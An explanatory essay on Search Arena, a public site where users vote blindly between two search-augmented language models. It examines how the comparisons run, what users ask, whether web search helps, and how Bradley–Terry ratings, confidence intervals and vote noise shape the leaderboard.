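# Judging search-augmented language models by user preference: what votes on search answers show, and what they miss

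## Search-augmented models and how a blind comparison between them runs

A search-augmented language model searches the web while it answers and writes its reply from what it retrieves, usually with citations. An ordinary language model relies on what it learned in training, which ends on some date, so it has no reliable source for last night's football score or this week's laptop prices. Live search provides current information and gives readers links they can, at least in principle, use to check the answer.

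A fixed test with known answers can compare search-augmented models on narrow questions. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short factual queries written by experts. But people also want shopping advice or a comparison of two tax regimes, and those requests have no answer key. Arena, a public evaluation site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, shows the person who posed the question answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. A statistical model turns the accumulated votes into a ranking. Search Arena, the part of the site where all the competing models can search the web, is the main example of this kind of evaluation.

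Each vote records that one person preferred one answer to another. How far the resulting ranking also shows which systems are most accurate, or most capable on the web, depends a good deal on how the votes are collected.

### From question to cited answer

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the main paper about the platform, uses asking for the best laptop for machine learning under $1,500 as an example of a request for a recommendation.

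The model can answer from its training or issue a search. Prices and product lines change every few months, so this question calls for a search, while a question about who painted the Mona Lisa probably does not. When a model should search is an unsettled design problem, and Miroyan and colleagues list it among those that future work could improve.

If the model searches, it first writes one or more queries, which need not resemble the user's words. For the laptop, it might ask for recent reviews, then graphics-card specifications, then current prices. A separate search module runs the queries and returns text from web pages, which the system adds to the user's question in the model's prompt. Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation. Miroyan and colleagues treat web search as a variant in which the system draws on the whole open web and the model can search several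 times, refining its queries based on earlier results.

Much of what a search returns is irrelevant, so the model filters it next. Filtering is easiest to observe in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In those steps, Miroyan and colleagues found the models comparing documents, reordering sources and discarding irrelevant ones. They also found that reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, and suspect that filtering is the cause. That is plausible, but a short list of citations could also come from a model that used many sources and credited only a few.

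Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations to individual claims. A reader has to open the cited page to find out whether it supports the claim.

Search-augmented models only read the web. If a user asks about trains from Berlin to Prague, the model finds a timetable, reports the departure times and cites the page. A browser agent, which is a model that can click, type, scroll and submit forms in a browser, could open the railway's site, enter the date, pick a seat and buy the ticket. A mistake by the agent may therefore leave the user with a ticket for the wrong day, rather than just a wrong answer. Search Arena compares written answers and doesn't test actions such as buying a ticket.

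### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Miroyan and colleagues gathered their data through an early version of the site, where a battle went as follows.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena reached the search models through a separate tab. They did not have to log in, but they had to accept terms of service that let the platform publish their conversations. The separate tab affects the results because people who know that a model can look things up ask it different questions and expect different answers. In Text Arena, the site's general chat section, users typically assume that the models have no outside information.

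The visitor then typed a question, and two models answered it. The answers appeared side by side, labeled A and B, with no sign of which company's model had written each. Each answer had clickable inline citations and a fold-out list of references.

The platform randomly chose which model appeared on the left and which on the right. If one model always appeared on the left and voters favored that side, the ranking would count that preference in the model's favor. Random placement does not remove this bias, but it spreads the benefit evenly across the models.

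After reading the answers, the visitor could vote or ask a follow-up question, which went to the same two models. Miroyan and colleagues report on their conference poster that 77.6 percent of conversations had a single turn, 13.7 percent had two and 4.0 percent had three. Visitors voted with one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Without the fourth button, two equally useless answers would look the same in the data as two equally good ones.

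Voting was optional, and only about half of the conversations in the published data include a vote. Visitors could vote at any point, so someone who asked three questions before voting gave one verdict on three pairs of answers. In that verdict, a strong first answer may have counted for more or less than a weak third one.

In this set-up, unlike in most paid annotation work, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Miroyan and colleagues call this pairing critical because only that person knows the intent behind the question. A request for "the best laptop" might come from a student who needs something light or from an engineer who will keep it plugged in, and an outside judge would have to guess which.

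The site has changed since then, but the procedure has changed less. When Search Arena moved to Arena's main site in the summer of 2025, users reached it through a globe icon in the chat box, according to the announcement by King, Miroyan and Wu. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page last updated on 20 November 2026, still describes users voting between two anonymous models and then seeing both names. The same two models answer follow-up prompts until the user votes, and then new models replace them. The platform shares some of the feedback with developers, according to LMArena's 2025 guide *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*.

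A larger change came in March 2026, when Arena began converting 10 percent of its direct-chat sessions, in which the user picks a model by name, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Votes from these battles have counted toward the rankings since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In 2025 Arena had excluded votes from direct chat, and from side-by-side chat with two named models, because the models were not anonymous. The converted battles start partway through a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder than those in ordinary battles. Arena discards converted battles that users skip, so every remaining vote is for A or B, without ties.

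The new votes also showed that voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one they had been chatting with. After a chat with a Google model, for example, Google's entry in the battle had an advantage. Arena now estimates both biases and corrects for them when it calculates the ratings for search, text, vision and documents. The correction seems sensible, but a battle that interrupts a chat with a known model is a less clean comparison than one in which both models are anonymous from the start.

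### Hiding the names when the citations give them away

The comparison has to be blind because a voter who recognises a model may vote for the brand. Hiding the models' names mostly prevents this in plain text chat, but citations in search answers can also reveal the provider, since each one formats them differently. One company may put a small number after the sentence where another prints the name of the site, and a regular visitor could learn to tell them apart.

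Forcing all answers into a single format would have removed the clue, but it would also have changed what voters were judging, because the look of a citation affects how people take in an answer. In its first analysis of the votes, from spring 2025, Arena described a compromise that it calls style randomisation. The platform shows an answer either in a standardised format or in the provider's original one, in a version agreed with that provider. Only some voters therefore see the format that could give away the provider, and comparing the two groups of votes shows how much the format matters. Arena introduced the agreed styles after the launch, so it discarded the earlier battles and kept about 7,000 of more than 11,000 votes.

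The format mattered very little. When Arena added a variable for the standardised format to the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind its rankings, scores and ranks hardly changed. Answers in the standardised format did slightly better, with a statistically significant coefficient of 0.044 (p below 0.05), where zero would mean no association with winning. If 0.044 is read as a plain shift in log-odds, it raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50 percent to about 51.

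Arena then ran a second check that treated each combination of model and format as a separate competitor. Standardised citations raised the score or left it unchanged for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, but all the differences were within the margin of error. Miroyan and colleagues later reported that citation style had no significant effect on preferences or rankings in a larger dataset. The small positive coefficient in the early votes may therefore have been due to chance, and even if it was real, it was too small to determine which model ranked first.

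Changing the format barely changes which model wins. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the votes were blind, because neither analysis asked voters whether they had recognised a model. Providers also differ in answer length and in which sites they tend to cite, and a standard citation format doesn't hide those differences. A conversation can also reveal a model's identity outright. Arena filters votes for such leaks, and reported in January 2026 that it had started to apply the filter more consistently.

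### What exactly competes

The leaderboard ranks programming interfaces (APIs), the versions that companies offer to software developers, each with particular settings, though the entries' names look like those of consumer products. OpenAI's entries in 2025 ran on its web search API, which both Arena and the later paper point out is different from the search feature in ChatGPT. Someone who picks a consumer app by its place on the leaderboard is therefore assuming that the app performs like the API, which nobody has tested there.

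The setting that matters most for search is one that Perplexity and OpenAI call search_context_size. It controls how much web content the system retrieves and passes to the model. Arena left it at medium by default and entered some models a second time with the value at high. One OpenAI variant also received the user's country, which the platform worked out from the internet address. In spring 2025 the field consisted of twelve entries from three companies. It is history now, but the published dataset consists of these models' answers:

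| Provider | Entry | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | sonar, sonar-pro, sonar-reasoning | default |
| Perplexity | sonar-pro-high, sonar-reasoning-pro-high | high search context |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash, gemini-2.5-flash, gemini-2.5-pro | Google Search switched on |
| OpenAI | gpt-4o-mini-search, gpt-4o-search | default |
| OpenAI | gpt-4o-search-high | high search context |
| OpenAI | gpt-4o-search-high-loc | user's country passed to the model |

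The dataset itself contains thirteen models. The thirteenth may be a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without search, which the researchers entered as an experiment. During these weeks they gave no provider early access to the data and entered no unreleased models.

A model's search context setting can affect how often it wins. Among those first 7,000 votes, Arena saw no clear difference between sonar-pro and sonar-pro-high (52 to 48 percent), and plain sonar, a more basic model, beat sonar-pro-high in 60 percent of their battles. Arena concluded that a larger search context does not necessarily help and might even hurt. But in the full dataset, Miroyan and colleagues found that sonar-pro won 63.9 percent of its battles on average with the high setting and 57.6 percent with the medium one, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). For GPT-4o, the same change made no significant difference.

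The later figures are more trustworthy because they rest on more votes and average over many opponents, while the early ones came from single pairings with few battles each. The location feature shows how unreliable a single pairing can be. The variant that was given the user's country beat the otherwise identical variant in 58 percent of their direct battles but ranked below it overall.

More recent entries also have settings in their names. On 13 October 2026, Arena added eight models to the search leaderboard, including claude-fable-5.1-high, gpt-6-astra-max and claude-opus-5.5-medium. The last word generally gives the level of reasoning effort, or how much working the model does before it answers. The same model at a different level would be a separate entry and could rank differently. Several of the 2025 entries were special search editions, while many of the newer ones are general-purpose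 models with web search switched on.

### From a research tab to a company

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Search Arena opened on 18 March 2025, the date of the first published votes, although King and colleagues put the launch in April. Over the next seven weeks it logged roughly 800 to 1,500 conversations a day, with dips at weekends and peaks when a company updated a model.

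The researchers removed conversations with server errors, inconsistent configurations and other defects, and ran the rest through a Google tool that removes personal details such as email addresses and card numbers. The tool flagged about 2 percent of the conversations. Miroyan and colleagues released the remaining 24,069 conversations, with 12,652 votes, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. The files also include technical records that voters did not see, such as the addresses of the retrieved pages. Anyone may reuse the files under a Creative Commons licence, and AI developers have done so. For example, the data was used in training the language model Olmo 3, according to Miroyan and colleagues' poster. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

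The platform moved out of the laboratory and became a company in the spring of 2025. On 6 August of that year it opened a public search leaderboard, having added xAI and Anthropic to the three providers it already covered. In September it began to sell evaluations to businesses and model developers. On 28 January 2026 it announced that it was changing its name from LMArena to Arena. By June the paid service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (Constantin, 2026). Some of the firms that Arena ranks are therefore potential customers, which is a reason to care how open the method is, though it is not evidence of bias.

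The number of search votes has grown fast. LMArena's *Search Arena* leaderboard of 5 November 2025 listed 88,195 votes on 11 models. Arena (2026) counted 247,944 votes on 22 models on 25 February 2026, and Arena (2026) counted 335,858 votes on 23 models on 26 March. About as many votes were added between those two dates as the leaderboard had held in total in November. Arena added at least 19 more entries to the search ranking between 26 March and mid-October, so the March figures understate the field.

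The published dataset contains 12,652 votes, less than 4 percent of the March total, and it covers models that several newer generations have since replaced. Yet most of the detailed findings about what search users prefer come from it, because researchers can read its conversations as well as the scores.

Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across the whole platform at the end of June 2026. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and said it had tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Even if the number of search votes doubled between March and June, they would still make up less than 1 percent of the 82 million votes.

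## The questions people bring and which of them need a web search

Miroyan and colleagues report that the published Search Arena data came from 11,650 people, who held about two conversations each on average. Judging by their IP addresses, 18.7 percent were in the United States, 9.9 percent in Russia, 5.9 percent in Germany and 5.5 percent in China. The remaining 60 percent were spread across 132 other countries.

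English accounts for 58.3 percent of the data, Russian for 11.8 percent and Chinese for 7.0 percent. More than 11 percent of the prompts are multilingual. The dataset contains 71 languages, but only 30 appear in at least ten conversations, which leaves too little data to compare models in the other 41. Users continued past the first answer in 22.4 percent of conversations, typically with a clarification or a follow-up question.

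Miroyan and colleagues used software to group 11,764 distinct English prompts by topic. Technology comparisons were the largest group, at 22.0 percent, followed by market analysis at 12.3 percent and entertainment characters at 10.6 percent. Health and shopping ranked lower. This is roughly what one would expect from people who visit a research site to try out chatbots, and the general public probably searches for a different mix of topics.

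### Nine kinds of request

A prompt's topic doesn't show what the person wants done, so Miroyan and colleagues also classified the prompts by intent. Three of them described 100 random English prompts in their own words, then together merged their descriptions into nine categories. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to apply these categories to the full dataset for about $20. Each prompt was given one primary intent, and a secondary one if it had a clear second goal.

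The researchers checked the labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On 150 prompts in English, Russian and Chinese, GPT-4.1 and the human labelers reached 0.812. That is a strong result, but it counts matches among the top two intents. When the human labelers compared only their primary labels, on 100 prompts, they reached 0.65 with one another, against 0.79 for the top two. The published shares rest on primary labels, where people disagree more.

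The shares below come from the conference poster by Miroyan and colleagues, and the examples from the definitions in their paper.

| Intent | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual lookup | 19.3% | Who invented lambda calculus? |
| Information synthesis | 18.6% | Summarize the main events of the French Revolution |
| Analysis | 10.9% | Analyze the pros and cons of nuclear energy |
| Recommendation | 10.8% | Which novels to read, for someone who likes literary fiction |
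| Explanation | 10.4% | How gradient descent works in machine learning |
| Creative generation | 9.5% | A humorous poem about SpongeBob |
| Guidance | 9.1% | How do I renew my passport online? |
| Text processing | 3.1% | Translate a paragraph from Spanish to English |

The remaining 8 percent or so should be the ninth category, Other, which covers prompts with no clear purpose. The paper's examples include the single word "pizza".

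Only about one prompt in five is a factual lookup, and Miroyan and colleagues use this result to argue that tests made up entirely of factual questions miss most of what people ask. Their argument holds, but most of the other categories also require correct facts. Information synthesis, as they define it, means collecting facts without judgment or personal advice, and together with factual lookups it makes up 38 percent of prompts. In a separate analysis of 100 prompts, the same researchers found that 43 percent called for a single, verifiable answer. Advice on which phone to buy also depends on getting the price and battery life right.

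Lookups are also much shorter, averaging 17.2 words against 66.7 for all other prompts. Text-processing requests are the longest, averaging 85.1 words, presumably because people paste in the text they want changed.

### How the prompts differ from SimpleQA and BrowseComp

Developers most often test search-augmented models with two sets of questions, SimpleQA and BrowseComp. Both are entirely in English and have fixed answers. SimpleQA's questions average 16.3 words, about the length of a factual lookup in Search Arena. BrowseComp's 1,266 questions average 103.3 words. A typical question gives clues about dates, places and events, and the model has to work out which person or thing fits all of them. Search Arena prompts average 57.1 words but range from a few words to long, detailed briefs.

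To measure the differences in content, Miroyan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 samples of 32 prompts from each of two sets and asked how the sets differed, repeating this 16 times. A second model reduced the suggestions to the five most common. A third model then judged whether each property applied to each of 100 held-out prompts. The table gives the main results, including a comparison with Text Arena. All the differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

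| Compared with | Property of the prompt | Search Arena | Other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Calls for one objective, verifiable answer | 43% | 97% |
| SimpleQA | Concerns a niche or little-known subject | 7% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | Asks for recent or real-time information | 35% | 7% |
| SimpleQA | Asks for in-depth explanation, analysis or steps | 28% | 0% |
| BrowseComp | Takes the form of a deductive puzzle | 3% | 80% |
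| BrowseComp | Sets explicit limits of time or place | 25% | 99% |
| BrowseComp | Requires combining several detailed clues | 36% | 92% |
| BrowseComp | Concerns a well-known subject | 75% | 48% |
| BrowseComp | Seeks practical advice or instructions | 29% | 1% |
| Text Arena | Asks for current facts about real things or events | 61% | 25% |
| Text Arena | Asks for programming help | 8% | 23% |

With 100 examples, a figure near 40 percent has a margin of error of about ten points. The figures also depend on how a property is worded. Creative requests made up 13 percent of Search Arena prompts when the description included rewriting and style changes, but 5 percent when it covered only stories, poems and the like. The procedure also selects for contrasts, so it finds the properties on which two sets differ most. These properties are good evidence of how Search Arena differs from the tests,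 but weaker evidence of what a typical prompt looks like.

Search Arena best covers everyday questions about well-known things, especially when the answer has changed recently or draws on several sources. A typical example is a comparison of two current phones. SimpleQA has few questions about recent events and BrowseComp has almost no practical ones, so Search Arena's votes add evidence on questions that those benchmarks mostly leave out.

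Few of the votes concern obscure facts. If 7 percent of the 24,069 conversations are about niche subjects, that is about 1,700 conversations. Perhaps half of those include a vote, and the votes are spread over 13 models. Long investigations are even rarer, since few people come to a free comparison site with a puzzle that takes an hour to solve, and those who do may not recognize the correct answer. SciArena, which applies Arena's voting method to questions about the scientific literature, is one attempt to collect preferences on more specialized research.

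Questions that depend on pages behind a login, such as when the landlord last wrote about the lease, are almost entirely missing. The models search the open web, and Arena's terms of service in 2025 asked visitors not to upload private information. In October 2026, Arena let users connect Gmail, Google Drive and their calendars to Agent Mode, a separate part of the site where models carry out tasks in several steps, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026).

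### How typical the mix is

Outside Arena, most chatbot use involves no search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people. ChatGPT searched the web in 6.1 percent of turns (a turn is one prompt and its answer), Grok in 5.6 percent, DeepSeek in 4.8 percent and Claude in 2.6 percent. These averages cover people's whole chat histories, and the share has risen over time on all four services, so current use of search is presumably higher. In the ChatGPT histories, travel questions led to a search more often than health questions.

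Search Arena therefore overrepresents one kind of chatbot use, by design. Miroyan and colleagues found that prompts averaged 594.9 words in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with models that could not search, which is ten times the average in Search Arena. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes an OpenAI study of consumer ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025, which classed 49 percent as asking, 40 percent as doing and 11 percent as expressing. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up 77 to 80 percent of conversations. Writing is one of the three leading uses of ChatGPT, while creative generation and text processing together account for less than 13 percent of Search Arena. This comparison is rough because the two sets of categories don't match exactly.

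People still divide their questions between chatbots and search engines. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) surveyed ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories. Even in this group, 40 percent preferred a traditional search engine for finding information, while 60 percent preferred AI tools. A query like "weather Berlin" typed into Google doesn't appear in collections of chatbot prompts, which may partly explain the small share of lookups in Search Arena.

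Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) found a very different mix of questions in *Agentic Search in the Wild*. They studied 14.44 million requests made from June to December 2025 to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for AI agents. Of the sessions they labeled, which had two to ten queries each, 88.6 percent were fact-seeking, 7.4 percent called for reasoning and 4.0 percent were about how to do something.

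This figure and the 19.3 percent in Search Arena can both be right, since open-ended questions break down into factual queries. Ning and colleagues saw only the queries that an agent sent, not the request that a person had given it. An agent asked to recommend a laptop would look up prices, weights and battery lives, so its session would look like a search for facts. DeepResearchGym's users also differ from Search Arena's. They are programs, connecting from 558 internet addresses in 25 countries, and many probably belong to researchers.

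It is therefore believable that people bring search models much more than lookups, but the exact share of each kind of question describes visitors to one website in the spring of 2025. These shares also cover all the conversations, while the ranking uses only the half with votes, and people may be more likely to vote on some kinds of question than on others.

### The same model with and without search

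Many prompts in Search Arena don't obviously need a web search, such as those asking for a poem about SpongeBob or the history of the French Revolution. Miroyan and colleagues tested what search contributes by running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental with and without it.

In Text Arena, voters compared the two versions with each other. The researchers turned off inline citations for the version with search so that voters would not favor it merely for having links. In Search Arena, voters compared the version without search with all the other models, each of which could search. The Text Arena comparison isolates the effect of search on a single model. The Search Arena comparison mixes that effect with differences between models and in how the answers look, since a model without search has no retrieved pages to cite.

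The 544 battles in Text Arena produced 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without and 245 ties. The 315 battles in Search Arena produced 126 votes for the models with search, 90 for Gemini without it and 99 ties.

Miroyan and colleagues report p-values of 0.244 for Text Arena and 0.009 for Search Arena. These match a one-sided sign test, which drops ties and treats every other vote as a coin toss. Without ties, Text Arena has 299 votes, and the chance of 156 or more heads in 299 tosses is 0.244. Search Arena has 216 votes, and the chance of 126 or more heads is 0.009. A one-sided test is appropriate when only one direction was in question from the start, but search could have helped or hurt, and the Text Arena value is for the direction in which search lost. A two-sided test, which counts equally large gaps in either direction, doubles both values, to 0.49 and 0.017.

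Search models still beat Gemini without search in Search Arena at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, though less strongly, and Text Arena still shows no significant difference. In Text Arena, the version with search won 47.8 percent of the decisive votes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 53 percent, so search could still be a modest disadvantage there.

The paper gives p-values for the separate intents in its text. The last column below shows these values doubled, which assumes that the researchers calculated them in the same way.

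| Setting | Intent | Version preferred | Reported p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Arena | Factual lookup | With search | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Text Arena | Information synthesis | With search | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| Text Arena | Text processing | Without search | 0.077 | 0.15 |
| Search Arena | Factual lookup | With search | 0.000058 | 0.00012 |
| Search Arena | Information synthesis | With search | 0.092 | 0.18 |

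The votes give good evidence of a difference only for lookups, and that evidence is weaker in Text Arena than in Search Arena. With eight intents to test, a cautious threshold for any single result is a p-value below about 0.006. The Search Arena lookup result easily meets that threshold, but the Text Arena one, at 0.024, does not. For information synthesis and text processing, the votes are only weak evidence of a difference.

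Prompts for analysis, creative generation and guidance produced many ties in Text Arena. Voters may have seen no benefit from search on these prompts. Search was optional for the model, so it may also have sometimes answered from memory in both versions. Ties were less frequent in Search Arena for every intent.

Miroyan and colleagues suggest that search wins lookups in Text Arena because its answers contain more precise details. Exact dates, figures or specifications appeared in 53.8 percent of lookup answers with search and 41 percent without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). For text processing, they point to the tidier lists and headings of the version without search (74.4 against 56.4 percent, p = 0.1). Both explanations are reasonable guesses.

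The overall result in Search Arena understates how much Gemini lost without search, because Gemini was one of the strongest models there. With search, it won 66.7 percent of its battles on average. Without search, it won 41.7 percent of its decisive votes, which matches the average win rate of the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash with search. The two percentages for Gemini are not strictly comparable, since the first averages over opponents and the second pools all votes, but that difference can't explain a gap as large as 25 points.

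### Who decides that a prompt needs the web

The experiment suggests that lookups benefit most from search, but a user's intent only roughly predicts whether a search is needed. Models can answer many lookups from memory, but they would have to search for the score to write a humorous poem about last night's match.

Models differ widely in how often they search the web. Amani and colleagues gave four of them the same 1,000 opening prompts from the donated chats. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. System prompts, the standing instructions that companies give their models, explain part of the difference. OpenAI's o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own system prompt and 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's, which is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat searched for.

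The researchers then had the models answer the same prompts with search disabled, and used a language model to grade the answers on a scale up to 5. On the 140 prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat had chosen to search, its score for factual correctness fell from 3.50 to 2.81 without search. On the 825 for which Claude had searched, its score rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. This may be because GPT searched rarely and picked prompts where search matters, while Claude searched on nearly all prompts, including many where it doesn't. The grader came within one point of human graders only 67 to 77 percent of the time, so Claude's small change means little, but GPT's larger drop is harder to dismiss.

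In 2025, visitors to Arena decided for themselves which questions needed a web search. To use search, they had to choose the search tab or, later, the globe icon, and LMArena told them to select the right tool for the job.

A classifier now decides for many users whether a prompt goes to Search Arena. Arena's help page (2026), last updated on 13 February, describes an Auto-Mode that picks the task type from the prompt unless the user switches it off. When Arena announced a new ranking for factual accuracy in July 2026, it explained that the classifier sends prompts to Search Arena if they probably need web access. Arena's November 2026 instructions for battles mention a single text box and no step for choosing search.

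Automatic routing changes who votes on search answers. Some people whose prompts the classifier redirects never thought about searching, and they may judge the answers as they would judge ordinary chat. The 2025 experiment relied on a clear split between people who expected a search and people who did not, and automatic routing makes that split less clear.

In 2025, a quarter of the sampled Text Arena prompts asked for current facts about the world. A working classifier would move many of those to Search Arena and send most requests for poems and translations the other way. Both shifts should raise the share of factual questions in Search Arena above its 2025 level. Prompts from converted direct chats shift the mix toward coding instead, since Arena found that they were longer and harder and included more coding.

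Search Arena began to collect votes faster at about the time that Auto-Mode appeared. LMArena reported 109,629 votes on 3 December 2025, and Arena reported 148,614 on 12 January 2026, an average of just under 1,000 new votes a day. By 29 January the total on Arena's leaderboard was 183,043, or about 2,000 new votes a day, and the pace in February was higher still. A screenshot on the Auto-Mode help page dates from 28 January, so routing may have contributed. But Arena also overhauled its processing of votes on 13 January and was adding models throughout, and the totals alone don't show how much each change contributed.

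A larger share of factual prompts can change how the models rank. In the 2025 data, Perplexity's sonar-pro-high won 59.9 percent of its battles on factual lookup and information synthesis prompts, while the two leading models won more than 68 percent. On all other prompts it won 66.7 percent, level with the leaders. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the two factual intents, winning 54.5 percent of its battles there and 46.1 percent elsewhere. More factual prompts would therefore have put sonar-pro-high further behind the leaders and helped Gemini 2.5 Flash.

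## How votes become a ranking

A model's win rate depends on the opponents it faced. Arena keeps adding strong models and retiring older ones, so a model added in 2026 has faced harder competition than one added in the spring of 2025, and comparing raw win rates would penalize the newer model. Arena avoids this problem by using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

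The model gives each competitor a strength, written β. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of winning a vote. Software uses all the votes at once to find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. These strengths can also be used to rank models that were never compared directly, as long as they are linked through comparisons with other models.

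The order of the votes makes no difference here, unlike in chess's Elo system, which updates both players' ratings after every game. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared four ranking methods and found that the method and its implementation could change the results even when the votes stayed the same.

Because each model gets a single score, the ranking can't show that a model does unusually well against a particular opponent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scores imply that A beats C by an even wider margin. Real votes don't always follow this pattern. For example, the OpenAI variant with the location feature beat the otherwise identical variant without it head to head but ranked below it, because results against all the other models counted too.

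### Ratings and ties

Arena converts the strengths to the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings:

R = constant + (400 / ln 10) × β

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model rated 400 points above another is favored ten to one to win a vote between them. The constant added to every rating is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. The top rating was 1151 in the 2025 paper and 1254 in March 2026, but that rise measures progress only if both leaderboards set the constant in the same way.

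On Arena's search leaderboard of 25 February 2026, an Anthropic model led with 1255 and an xAI model came second with 1225. The 30-point gap makes the exponent −0.075, so the leader should win 1 / (1 + 10^−0.075), or about 54 percent, of decisive battles between the two. By 26 March the top two ratings were 1254 and 1219, which implies 55 percent. First and last place were 248 points apart, which implies that the leader would win 81 percent of decisive battles against the last-place model.

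The formula doesn't account for ties. Chatbot Arena's original code counted a tie as half a win for each side, whichever of the two tie buttons the voter pressed. Under that rule, the 54 percent is the leader's wins plus half its ties. If 31 percent of battles ended in a tie, as in the 2025 experiment with Gemini in Search Arena, the leader would win about 56 percent of the rest.

Counting ties as half wins also treats every tie as evidence that the two models are equally strong. A tie between the first and last models on the board pulls their ratings together, even if the question was so easy that any model could have answered it. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions this reading and suggests that a tie may be better evidence about the question than about the models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues,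 2025) extends the statistical model to treat ties as a separate outcome.

### Intervals and ranges of ranks

Each rating has a 95 percent confidence interval, shown on the board as, for example, 1255±10. Until July 2025, Arena calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random samples from the votes, fitting ratings to each sample and measuring how much the ratings varied. It then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

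In the same update, Arena began weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that models that have been in the arena for a long time don't dominate the fit. This makes the intervals somewhat wider. Both changes are part of *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that LMArena published in December 2025.

A score's margin of error depends mostly on the number of votes. For near-even battles, it is roughly 680 / √n points, where n is the number of votes. This gives ±11 for the February leader, which had 3,607 votes, and ±5 for Anthropic's leading entry a month later, which had 16,183. The boards list ±10 and ±6.

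Since November 2025, Arena has shown two kinds of rank. The raw rank simply orders the models by rating. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the intervals allow:

- Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end

The xAI model in second place in February had a rating of 1225±8, an interval of 1217 to 1233. Only the leader's interval, 1245 to 1265, lay entirely above that, so the xAI model's best rank was 2. Its worst rank was 5 because four other models had intervals that extended above 1217. These were the leader and the three models ranked after xAI's, whose intervals reached 1225, 1224 and 1219.

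In March, the leader's rank spread was 1 to 1, and the next seven models all had a spread of 2 to 8. The ratings of those seven ran from 1219 to 1207, a gap that implies the highest would beat the lowest 52 percent of the time. Separating two neighbors 2 points apart would require an interval of about ±1 for each, or roughly 460,000 votes per model, which is more than the 335,858 votes on the whole board. Price or speed would be a better basis for choosing between the models in second and eighth place.

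Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a loose definition. In March, the 18th-place model had a spread of 13 to 20 and the 21st-place model had one of 19 to 21. They count as tied by this definition, although the first model's confidence interval was entirely above the second's.

The intervals cover only random variation in which battles and votes came in, and assume that the voters, questions and models stay the same. Between the two boards, the xAI model apparently fell from 1225±8 to 1207±6 as its votes grew from 4,687 to 17,142. (The copies of the boards give only company names, but xAI had four entries on both, and the other three barely moved.) The two intervals don't overlap, and the model dropped from second place to seventh, outside its earlier rank range of 2 to 5. A new Google entry accounts for only one of those five places. The early votes may have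 been unusually favorable, or the questions or the model may have changed. The rating of a model with a few thousand votes deserves more caution than its interval suggests.

### How noisy a vote is

Miroyan and colleagues had three expert annotators judge 100 sampled battles to check that users weren't voting at random. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the user 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be 60 or 75 percent.

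Suppose, as a simplification, that every battle has one better answer, and that users and experts each pick it independently 80 percent of the time. They would then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of battles, and one vote in five would go to the worse answer.

Random mistakes of this kind make the gaps between models look smaller, but they don't reverse the order. If 60 percent of voters preferred A, and one vote in five went to the wrong model by mistake, A would still win 56 percent of the votes. Collecting more votes averages out these mistakes, but it doesn't correct a preference that most voters share for the wrong reasons, such as a liking for answers that merely look thorough.

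Miroyan and colleagues reply that some disagreement is to be expected. They treat the preferred answer as the one that suited the user better, not necessarily the correct one, and only the user knows what they wanted. This is convincing for recommendations, but less so for the 43 percent of sampled prompts that had a single verifiable answer, since what the user wanted doesn't change which answer is correct. The agreement figure doesn't show whether a user who disagreed with the experts knew something they didn't or had only skimmed both answers.

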